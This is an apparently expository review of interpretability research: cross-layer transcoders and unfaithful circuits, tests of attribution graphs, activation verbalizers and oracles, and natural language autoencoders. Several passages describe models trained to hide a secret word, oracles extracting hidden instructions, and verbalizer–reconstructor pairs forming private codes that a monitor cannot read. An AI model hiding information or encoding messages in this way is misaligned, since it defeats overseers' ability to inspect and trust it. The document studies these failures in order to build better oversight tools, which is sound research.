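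*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, demonstrates this failure in a small network that computes logical functions by a known mechanism. The cross-layer transcoder represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour. An earlier write-up of the same work reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give different circuits in real language models. When they do, at least one of the circuits is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

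Separate transcoders remove the reward for skipping a layer, since no feature can add to two layers at once, but the shortcut remains possible. "Dallas" is still in the residual stream at layer 2, so a layer 2 feature could respond to it and add "Austin" without using "Texas".

One reader of the write-up suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs outside its training data, where a wrong mechanism should give wrong answers. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should pass this test, but he did not agree that passing would prove faithfulness. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school.

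### Memorised inputs and Jacobian matching

A transcoder for a single layer can be unfaithful too. A preliminary note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studies this in a network that computes absolute values, using |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The problem arises when the training data contain repeated inputs.

A smaller, invented version can be checked by hand. A network receives three numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. Most training inputs contain a single 1 or −1 and two zeros, but (1, 1, 1) also appears often. A transcoder that worked as the network does would need three active features for that input. It could instead learn one feature,

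ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2)

which equals 1 on the repeated input and 0 on all the others, and have it add (1, 1, 1) to the output. Suitable negative weights keep the other features inactive on that input. The transcoder is then right on every training example with fewer active features, but it has memorised one answer instead of computing three absolute values.

The network and the transcoder respond differently to small changes in the input. If *x*₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network outputs (1.1, 1, 1) and the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The *Jacobian* is the table of how sensitive each output is to each input. At the original input, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's is all ones.

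*Jacobian matching* adds a training penalty for differences between the two tables. The note explores this as a possible remedy but describes its results as very preliminary. In principle, the penalty would also penalize the Dallas shortcut, because the original layer 2 is sensitive to "Texas" in its input and the shortcut's layer 2 is not. The amount of computation is a practical obstacle, since a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million sensitivities for every token. The penalty also compares the original layer and its replacement only near the training inputs, so it can't guarantee that they respond alike to large changes.

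### High agreement in newer replacement models

Some replacement models from 2026 agree with their targets much more often than the 50% figure for the 18-layer model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 98.7% top-token agreement for the language model Qwen-3 0.6B. The two figures come from different kinds of prompts. Mao and colleagues' prompts end partway through a fixed answer format, such as the start of a list of facts about a user.

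Their study shows that this agreement reveals little about a particular circuit. They examined a memory system in which a language model extracts facts from conversations (*Write*), decides whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts (*Manage*), and answers questions from them (*Read*). For each task, they traced graphs on examples the model handled correctly and picked the ten features that recurred most often. They set these features to zero on new examples and recorded the change in the probability of the model's own top answer. The *causal gap* is the difference between this change and the change from zeroing random active features in the same layers.

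| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |

In the smallest model, the gaps for Write and Read were indistinguishable from zero. The features the replacement model identified for these two tasks mattered no more than random ones, even though the replacement model agreed with its target almost perfectly.

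Removing only ten features may not be enough. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the Write gap rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when Mao and colleagues removed 100 features instead of ten, and in the smallest model the traced features were spread over ten layers. The computation may also run through attention, which the graphs hold fixed. In either case, nobody could have predicted from the 98.7% which of the three circuits would pass the test.

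*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model can still classify images without task-specific training when cross-layer transcoders replace its MLP blocks. This result concerns task accuracy, which transcoders that rely on shortcuts could also preserve.

### Testing the graphs in the original network

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely", and test these by changing features in the original network rather than relying on the graph's scores. They also hope that shortcuts are less likely because the transcoder trains on varied text and has to match every layer's output, not just the final one. But matching every layer doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the shortcut in the Dallas example matches them all.

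In one test, they removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Part of this success follows from the method's design, as Ameisen and colleagues themselves point out. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm a single arrow. A more informative test is whether the effect continues from B to later features and the output as the graph predicts.

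The evidence for these later effects is weaker. Another test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original network, then compared their responses layer by layer. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the responses diverged more than their directions, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects just after a feature than for a long chain of effects.

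The case studies mostly agreed with the graphs, but some results were odd. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity to change an answer, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

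In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on 16 layers of FLUX.1, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over four steps. Each of their graphs explains the input to one feature rather than a whole image. For features in the part of the network that processes the image, other features accounted for 46% of the input and error terms for 30%.

To test a graph, they multiplied selected features by large negative numbers. The transcoder replaced the layers that contained those features, and the rest of the original network ran unchanged. Annotators who did not know which intervention had produced each image then compared it with the unmodified one.

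| Intervention | Outcome | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress cat features on a cat prompt | Cat disappears | 88.9% |
| Suppress text features for "cat", first two steps only | Cat disappears | 72.2% |
| Same, last two steps only | Cat disappears | 0% |
| Suppress dog features on a dog prompt | Dog disappears | 80.6% |
| Same | Cat appears | 2.8% |
| Invert a feature thought to hold cats back on dog prompts | Cat appears | 0% |
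| Suppress the dog features and invert that feature | Cat appears | 36.1% |

The zeros support the graphs as much as the high figures do, because the graphs showed text features losing their influence in the later steps and implied that removing the obstacle to a cat would not be enough while the dog features remained. The combined intervention worked much more often than either part alone, but it still failed on nearly two thirds of the images. It also used weaker suppression than the separate tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the inverted feature's contribution.

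Mazur and colleagues also tested whether using the graph to choose features worked better than simpler methods. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt specifies white. They suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three.

| Choice of the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
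| "Red" feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Features most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Features from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in colour over the co-activation method was not statistically significant, so much of what made the intervention work could have been found without tracing a circuit. The graph's features destroyed the object less often than the co-activation method did, but on one prompt, for a blue strawberry, they destroyed it in all 30 images.

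A successful intervention supports the features named in a graph, but it may not reveal a step the graph omits. In the Dallas example, the shortcut's graph predicts that suppressing the "Dallas" feature will make "Austin" less likely. Suppressing it in the original network removes "Texas" from the output of layer 1, so layer 2 no longer produces "Austin", as predicted. But the graph has no separate "Texas" feature, so someone working from the graph alone wouldn't think to test for one. Finding it would require searching the original activations without relying on the transcoder's features, for example by training distributed alignment search to swap the state between prompts.

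## Language models that answer questions about activations

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives another model's activations in place of part of its own input. Researchers can ask it a question in English, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and get an answer in English, whereas a transcoder gives them features to name and a graph to follow.

When a language model (the verbalizer) answers questions about a target network's activations, its own knowledge of the world is an auxiliary pathway. For example, if the target network processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and the verbalizer is asked for this person's country, it might answer "Pakistan". It may have read the country from the activations, or it may have recovered only the name and inferred the country from it.

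### Two ways to insert an activation

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a family of methods that can work without training. Researchers run the target network *M* on a source prompt *S* and copy the activation at token *i* and layer ℓ. They then run the verbalizer *M*′, which can be the same network as *M*, on a second prompt *T* and overwrite its activation at token *i*′ and layer ℓ′ with the copy. If *T* is "The country of origin for x" and the copy replaces the activation at "x", the verbalizer completes the sentence using the information in the copy.

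*Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT), by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbalizer on a dataset called *LatentQA*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a commercial language model writes the examples. Training then works like this:

1. The commercial model writes a *control prompt*, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question about it and the answer.
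2. The target network processes the control prompt, and researchers record one layer's activations at every token.
3. They insert these activations into an early layer of the verbalizer, followed by the question.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer to make the written answer more likely.

The answer in step 4 comes from the control prompt alone, so a verbalizer that reconstructs the prompt from the activations can answer correctly without learning anything else about the target network.

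Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised an earlier form of this worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined a model that predicts what a camera will record in a vault containing a diamond. A second model, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter can only be trained on cases where people know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same answers as one that infers what a person would conclude from the footage. An accurate report matters most when someone has tampered with the camera, and in that case these reporters give different answers.

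### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers provide *privileged* information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. They started with a benchmark from earlier work on Patchscopes and LIT. A typical item gives the target network a phrase about a New Zealand coin and asks the verbalizer for the official currency.

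An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens. LIT produces one answer for each source layer. Patchscopes inserts the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers (32 for Llama 3.1 8B) in turn and succeeds if any of the resulting answers is correct. Li and colleagues averaged both scores over source layers 1 to 15.

They compared these methods with the same language model given the original text and the question, but no activations. They also trained an *inverter* to reconstruct the text from layer 15's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer:

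| Question (number of items) | Original text only | Reconstructed text | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency (128) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food's country (36) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's company (864) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
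| Average of the six | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

LIT must use the activations, since it has no other source for which country or athlete the text mentions. But on average it gets no more from them than the text provides, so a good score on this benchmark is not evidence of privileged information. Results were similar for Ministral, another model with 8 billion parameters, where the averages were 0.68 for the text alone, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

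The two athlete questions, which make up two thirds of the items, are a possible exception to the average result. LIT was significantly better than the text-only model on both. If every item counts equally, LIT scores about 0.71 and the text-only model 0.66. Li and colleagues point out that the 20-token limit penalises wordy answers, which ordinary chat models tend to give. But when they fine-tuned a text-only model on LatentQA, which should make its answers shorter, it scored only 0.52 and 0.39 on the athlete questions when answering from the reconstructed text. The activations may therefore have helped with athletes, although the experiment wasn't designed to establish this.

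Patchscopes copies only one token's activation, and the inverter recovers much less from it. For example, the inverter reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on such reconstructions matched or beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and companies, though they did worse on athletes and constellations. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. Their average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same computations one after another instead of in parallel.

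The wording of the question can also supply the answer. When Li and colleagues prompted the LIT verbalizer with the claim that the official currency "must be" the shekel, its output agreed with the claim, although the activations came from a phrase about a New Zealand coin.

### Real, shuffled and invented facts

To separate what the target knows from what the verbalizer knows, Li and colleagues built *PersonaQA*. It contains 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained target networks on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, in three versions:

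- In the *correlated* version, the facts suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the *shuffled* version, the names stay the same but the facts move between people. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the *fantasy* version, both names and facts are invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target then processed only "My name is" followed by a name, and a verbalizer without this training answered questions about the person. The table gives accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

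| Facts the target learned | Name only, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score in the first row falls nearly to zero once the name no longer suggests the answer, so it is weak evidence that LIT reads the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues also checked the answers about the shuffled target against the *original* facts, which that target had never learned. This works as a target swap, because the verbalizer and the names stay the same while the target's facts change. For country, LIT matched the original facts 94% of the time and the shuffled ones 3% of the time, so the verbalizer kept giving the country that the name suggests.

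Patchscopes' higher scores on shuffled facts, 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, may partly reflect guessing, because it gets 32 attempts at categories with few common answers. Li and colleagues asked a model that was not given the activations the same question 32 times and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. That model scored 0.19 in both categories.

### When the verbalizer knows more than the target

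Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on the fantasy world. They invented 200 people, trained the target on all of them and the verbalizer on 160, and tested on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe to predict each attribute from the target's activations. In another experiment, they replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy world.

| Average accuracy over six attributes | LIT | Patchscopes | Linear probe |
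|---|---|---|---|
| Target knows the invented people | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Target does not know them | 0.27 | 0.37 | – |

A faithful verbalizer should score zero in the second row, because the target does not contain those facts. LIT instead scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer's answers come from its own knowledge, and that it may need training on the same data as the target.

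These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each attribute in this larger dataset has at most ten possible answers. If ten answers were equally common, random guessing would score 0.10, and four different guesses would include the right answer 40% of the time, which is more than Patchscopes averaged with 32 attempts. If some answers were more common, always giving the most common one would score higher than random guessing, but Li and colleagues do not report that baseline.

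The verbalizer may therefore have learned the list of possible answers rather than facts about particular people. Before its LatentQA training, it could complete 97% of the favourite-sport facts it had learned, but in the second row's experiment LIT got only 26% of sports right. That looks more like guessing from a short list than recalling facts, unless the later training made the facts harder to recall. In the first row's experiment, the verbalizer had never learned about the 40 test people, so knowledge of them can't explain its score.

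Since the probe did no better than LIT, the facts may not have been readily available in those activations, so LIT's low score does not establish that the verbalizer missed information that was there. The zeros on the original invented people are ambiguous for the same reason. That target model could complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with 86% accuracy, but processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not have produced a representation of the country at the layers the verbalizer read. To answer correctly, the verbalizer also had to spell an unfamiliar word such as "Zephyrball".

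Two of the paper's conclusions hold up despite this. The feature extraction benchmark can't show that a verbalizer has access to privileged information, and a verbalizer will supply answers that the target could not have provided. An ordinary Llama has never learned that anyone plays Zephyrball, so the word must have come from the verbalizer, even if only as a guess. The claim that verbalizers need the target's training data does not follow from these results.

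Another of Li and colleagues' tests suggests that some of the target's knowledge can reach the verbalizer. They described a person using the shuffled facts, ended the prompt with "Their name is", and read the activations with a verbalizer trained only on the correlated facts. When the target had been trained on the shuffled facts, the verbalizer recovered part of the name up to 14% of the time, though never the full name. It never recovered any part from a target trained on the correlated facts. Li and colleagues explain that the target was already about to output the first name, and that the verbalizer, which shares its origins, finished the computation.

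### Activation oracles and secret words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied to an earlier version of this work by training verbalizers on more varied questions. Their *activation oracles* learn from about a million examples: 64,000 from LatentQA, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, and 600,000 in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the activations it receives. They add each activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token:

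*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so that activations from different layers reach the oracle at a workable scale. For example, if *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the oracle receives *v* at a twentieth of its original length.

The original PersonaQA data were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version, covering 100 people. They trained each oracle on the original model's activations and applied it to a copy that had learned the shuffled facts. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all the training data. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 35%, but the extra data made no clear difference.

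They argue that low scores may partly reflect how the target stores its facts. The fine-tuned targets answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy, but were only about 55% accurate on yes-or-no versions, where guessing gives 50%. Another possible explanation for the rise to 14% is that training teaches the oracle to answer the question directly. Running the same oracle on the original model's activations for the same names would distinguish between these explanations.

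Karvonen and colleagues got stronger evidence from a game called *Taboo*. They used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained by other researchers to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. They gave the copies a prompt that demanded the word without containing it, then asked the oracle what the secret was. Because the prompt doesn't depend on the secret, an oracle that relied only on the text would give the same answer for every copy and be right for at most one of the 20, or 5%. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

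*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.6% on a Taboo task. When the oracle was asked for ten answers per case and only cases where at least eight agreed were kept, 19.4% of cases remained, and 94.3% of the answers to those were correct.

These results show that an oracle can recover which word a particular copy is hiding, a fact absent from both the input and the oracle's own training. The word itself is familiar, though, whereas in PersonaQA the verbalizer had to recover both an unknown fact about an invented person and an unfamiliar word. Taboo also trains the target to use its secret throughout a conversation, which may make the secret easier to find than an invented person's favourite drink.

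A secret that an oracle can recover may not be privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on two other kinds of secret, the user's gender and a hidden instruction. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting methods on only two of the three tasks. The most successful prompting method had the model continue a text beginning "The secret is".

### A sparse list between the activations and the answer

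An activation oracle gives an answer but no indication of what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to make the answer traceable by adding a bottleneck. An *encoder* reduces each token's activation *a* to a short list of concepts:

*a*′ = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*a* + *b*)

*W*₁ and *b* score 32,768 concepts, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and *W*₂ converts the remaining scores back into an activation. A *decoder*, which starts as a copy of the target network, receives only *a*′ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

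Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder on web text, using the activations from one passage to predict the words that follow. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. They keep only conversations in which the target's answers consistently reflect the assumption, which ties the labels to the target's behaviour more closely than LatentQA does. On gender and age, which this training left out, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations when the first stage used at least 36 million tokens.

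The bottleneck lets users inspect the evidence for an answer, but it does not prevent the decoder from reconstructing the text. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, ignoring their strengths, while Llama's vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens. Each list could therefore identify its token and much of the context. A concept's description can also be a poor guide to what the concept contributes. In one example, the target assumed the user was male, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the user's message.

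Huang and colleagues describe another case where the target refuses a harmful request and cites the user's safety, but the decoder cites legal liability. Concepts associated with liability are active, and they take this as a sign that liability influenced the refusal. The active concepts show that the decoder's answer fits its concept list, but to find out whether liability influenced the refusal, researchers would have to suppress those concepts in the target's activations and check whether it still refused.

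### Questions that are harder to answer from the text

Bauer and colleagues think that LatentQA encourages some of these failures, because its questions are often about details of a complicated prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations, which rewards text reconstruction or guessing. Bauer and colleagues built a replacement from the target model's written reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text.

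Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Using several layers at once, more of the target model's own text, and stronger insertion of the activations raised it further to 0.435. The answers became less vague, but the oracles still hallucinated often, and they did not beat linear probes even after further training on specific tasks.

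An oracle might still answer the new questions by reconstructing the text of the first part of the reasoning. Because it starts as a copy of the target model, it could then continue the reasoning much as the target would. Comparing the oracle with the target given the same text helps test this. In one comparison, the question was why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original activation oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50 tokens' activations. The second score was higher than the target model's when it answered from the full text.

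An oracle's stated answer can also hide information it has extracted. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was only 50% accurate because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But the probability it gave "Yes" relative to "No" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues expect better training from natural language autoencoders, which score a written explanation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

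## Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so they can only be trained on facts that researchers can already label. A *natural language autoencoder* needs no labels. A verbalizer writes text about an activation, a second model, the *reconstructor*, rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards a close match to the original. The text is the auxiliary latent variable, and a close match shows only that the text contains enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation.

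### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor together

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the method to three of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target network. So does the reconstructor, except that it keeps only the layers up to the one being explained. One training step works like this:

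1. Run the target network on a text and record the activation *h* at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Insert *h* into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and let the verbalizer write an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give *z*, without the original text, to the reconstructor, which returns an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour explanations that led to small errors.

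Both models minimise

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

with every activation rescaled to length 1. The reported score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. For example, if guessing *h̄* every time gives an error of 0.50 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads a passage and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. FVE is 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. The verbalizer therefore learned to write about what the model "expects" or "considers"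 from guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made without access to any activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective does not require explanations to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The pair of models could succeed by inventing a code or copying the input. The researchers rely on the warm start, and a penalty for drifting from it, to keep the explanations in ordinary English. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

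### Hypotheses from explanations

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and long before the answer began. Across five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly named the language of the coming answer and hardly ever named other foreign languages. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, but the evidence came from the training data, where they later found such examples.

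Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the explanations. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But many of the explanations' claims about the input were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They advise reading for themes that recur across tokens.

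### The claim-flip test

Suppose an explanation mentions "a recipe for lemon cake". The *claim-flip test* changes this to "a recipe for orange cake", leaves the rest alone and runs the reconstructor again. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls a claim *grounded* if

*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with the claim flipped) > τ

where *r* measures how similar the rebuilt activation is to the real one. It is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. If flipping the cake lowered *r* from 0.84 to 0.83, the claim would be ungrounded at a threshold τ of 0.05. Grounding in this sense concerns only the reconstructor. A grounded claim can be false, and an ungrounded one can be true.

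Dingeto tested a released pair for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model. The average *r* was 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at τ = 0.05. The share was 4.2% at τ = 0.02 and 1.6% at τ = 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related control, the score identified a topic encoded in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%, which is still small. The test also depends on edits that change only the target claim. One editing model often rewrote more than that, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold, so Dingeto used another model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

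Larger changes to the explanations show what the score does depend on:

| Change to the explanation | *r* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor needs the general topic, which many words convey together, so one wrong detail has little effect on the reconstruction. Many details may not be in the activation. After correction for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from a single activation only about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the general topic. The verbalizer presumably fills in missing details with plausible guesses, much as question-answering verbalizers draw on their own knowledge.

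Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims left the share of such claims about the same. The verbalizer instead learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised the reward.

### Private codes and an independent reconstructor

To know exactly which claims are true, Dingeto trained small target networks on artificial stories. Each story names a person, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The verbalizer reads an activation from before the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. The table shows one story and how much *r* fell when Dingeto flipped each stated detail. The last two columns come from a network trained with RECAP, the remedy described below.

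| Detail | Truth | Standard explanation | Fall in *r* | With RECAP | Fall in *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

The standard explanation got four of the five details wrong, yet *r* was 0.94. Three of the wrong details were grounded, so replacing "mirror" made the reconstruction worse even though the story has no mirror. Dingeto calls such wording a *private code* if only the verbalizer and reconstructor that trained together rely on it. If a verbalizer usually wrote "mirror" for stories about a compass, its reconstructor would learn to turn "mirror" into a compass activation, just as a predictor can learn to read a label from the positions in a mask.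 "Paint" can't describe the activation, so the pair must use the word to convey something else.

Private codes appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with a marketplace version. For the affected details, the share of claims that were grounded was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

Replacing the reconstructor with one never exposed to the pair's explanations tests for a private code. With this *independent reconstructor*, the share of grounded claims in the coded details fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse at reconstruction.

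The released Qwen pair has a different problem, since its score survives paraphrasing, which would disrupt a code based on particular words. The experiment with artificial stories also makes codes unusually easy to form, because each explanation fills the same few gaps from a short list of words. It therefore shows that ordinary training can produce private codes, but not how often this happens in large models.

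### Changing the target network to make it readable

Dingeto's remedy, *RECAP*, trains the target network instead of the verbalizer. It adds small linear predictors, called *heads*, that must recover chosen facts from the activation. The training loss becomes

language-modelling loss + *w* × head loss

where *w* sets the weight of the second term. Researchers then discard the heads and test the activations with newly trained probes.

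In the artificial stories, RECAP made the chosen details fully readable and raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats. New verbalizers stated those details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were weaker on ordinary text with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. With 64 chosen words, probes detected which were present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The extra loss was 0.010 nats, indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the extra loss was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or a 15% to 22% rise in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The words the verbalizer stated were true 44% of the time, up from 6%, but grounded false wording remained common.

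When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of the gain.

The main objection to RECAP is that it changes the network being explained, so, like a causal proxy, it can't explain an existing network. A developer could avoid this problem by using RECAP from the start and deploying the resulting network, but the chosen facts still might not influence its behaviour. Dingeto found that replacing the activation barely affected the network's output, and concluded that RECAP certifies what an activation stores but not whether the model uses it.

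### Identification and discrimination

*Identification* means working out which activation an explanation belongs to. *Discrimination* means telling a true description of that activation from a similar false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that training rewards only identification, because training never compares two descriptions of the same activation.

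Denamganaï tested this with a released Qwen 2.5 7B pair and 40 real chatbot conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate text into an activation, and the test selected the text whose activation was closer to the real one. This should favour the method, since a human reader cannot compare a text with the real activation.

| Competing text | How often the original explanation won |
|---|---|
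| Explanation of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same explanation with one claim falsified | 60.2% (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%) |
| Same explanation with one word swapped, not necessarily falsifying a claim | 48.0% to 50.9%, depending on the method |

In a further test, the reconstructor had to match each text with its activation among all 40. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% with the falsified ones, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

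One explanation concerned a user's question about trademark compliance. The false version changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left eight other claims intact. Edits this small hardly affect the score because they move the rebuilt activation only slightly, and nearly at right angles to its existing error. The rebuilt activation typically lies about 22 degrees from the real one, and changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new error is roughly √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, which matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, much more than a false claim did.

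The 60.2% figure calls for some caution because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, and verbalizers invent many details. If "trademark" was already wrong, the test compared two false claims, and even a perfect judge would have had no reason to prefer the original. The activation may also not record whether the subject was trademark or copyright, in which case no one could tell which was right from the activation alone. The identification result doesn't depend on the original explanation being true.

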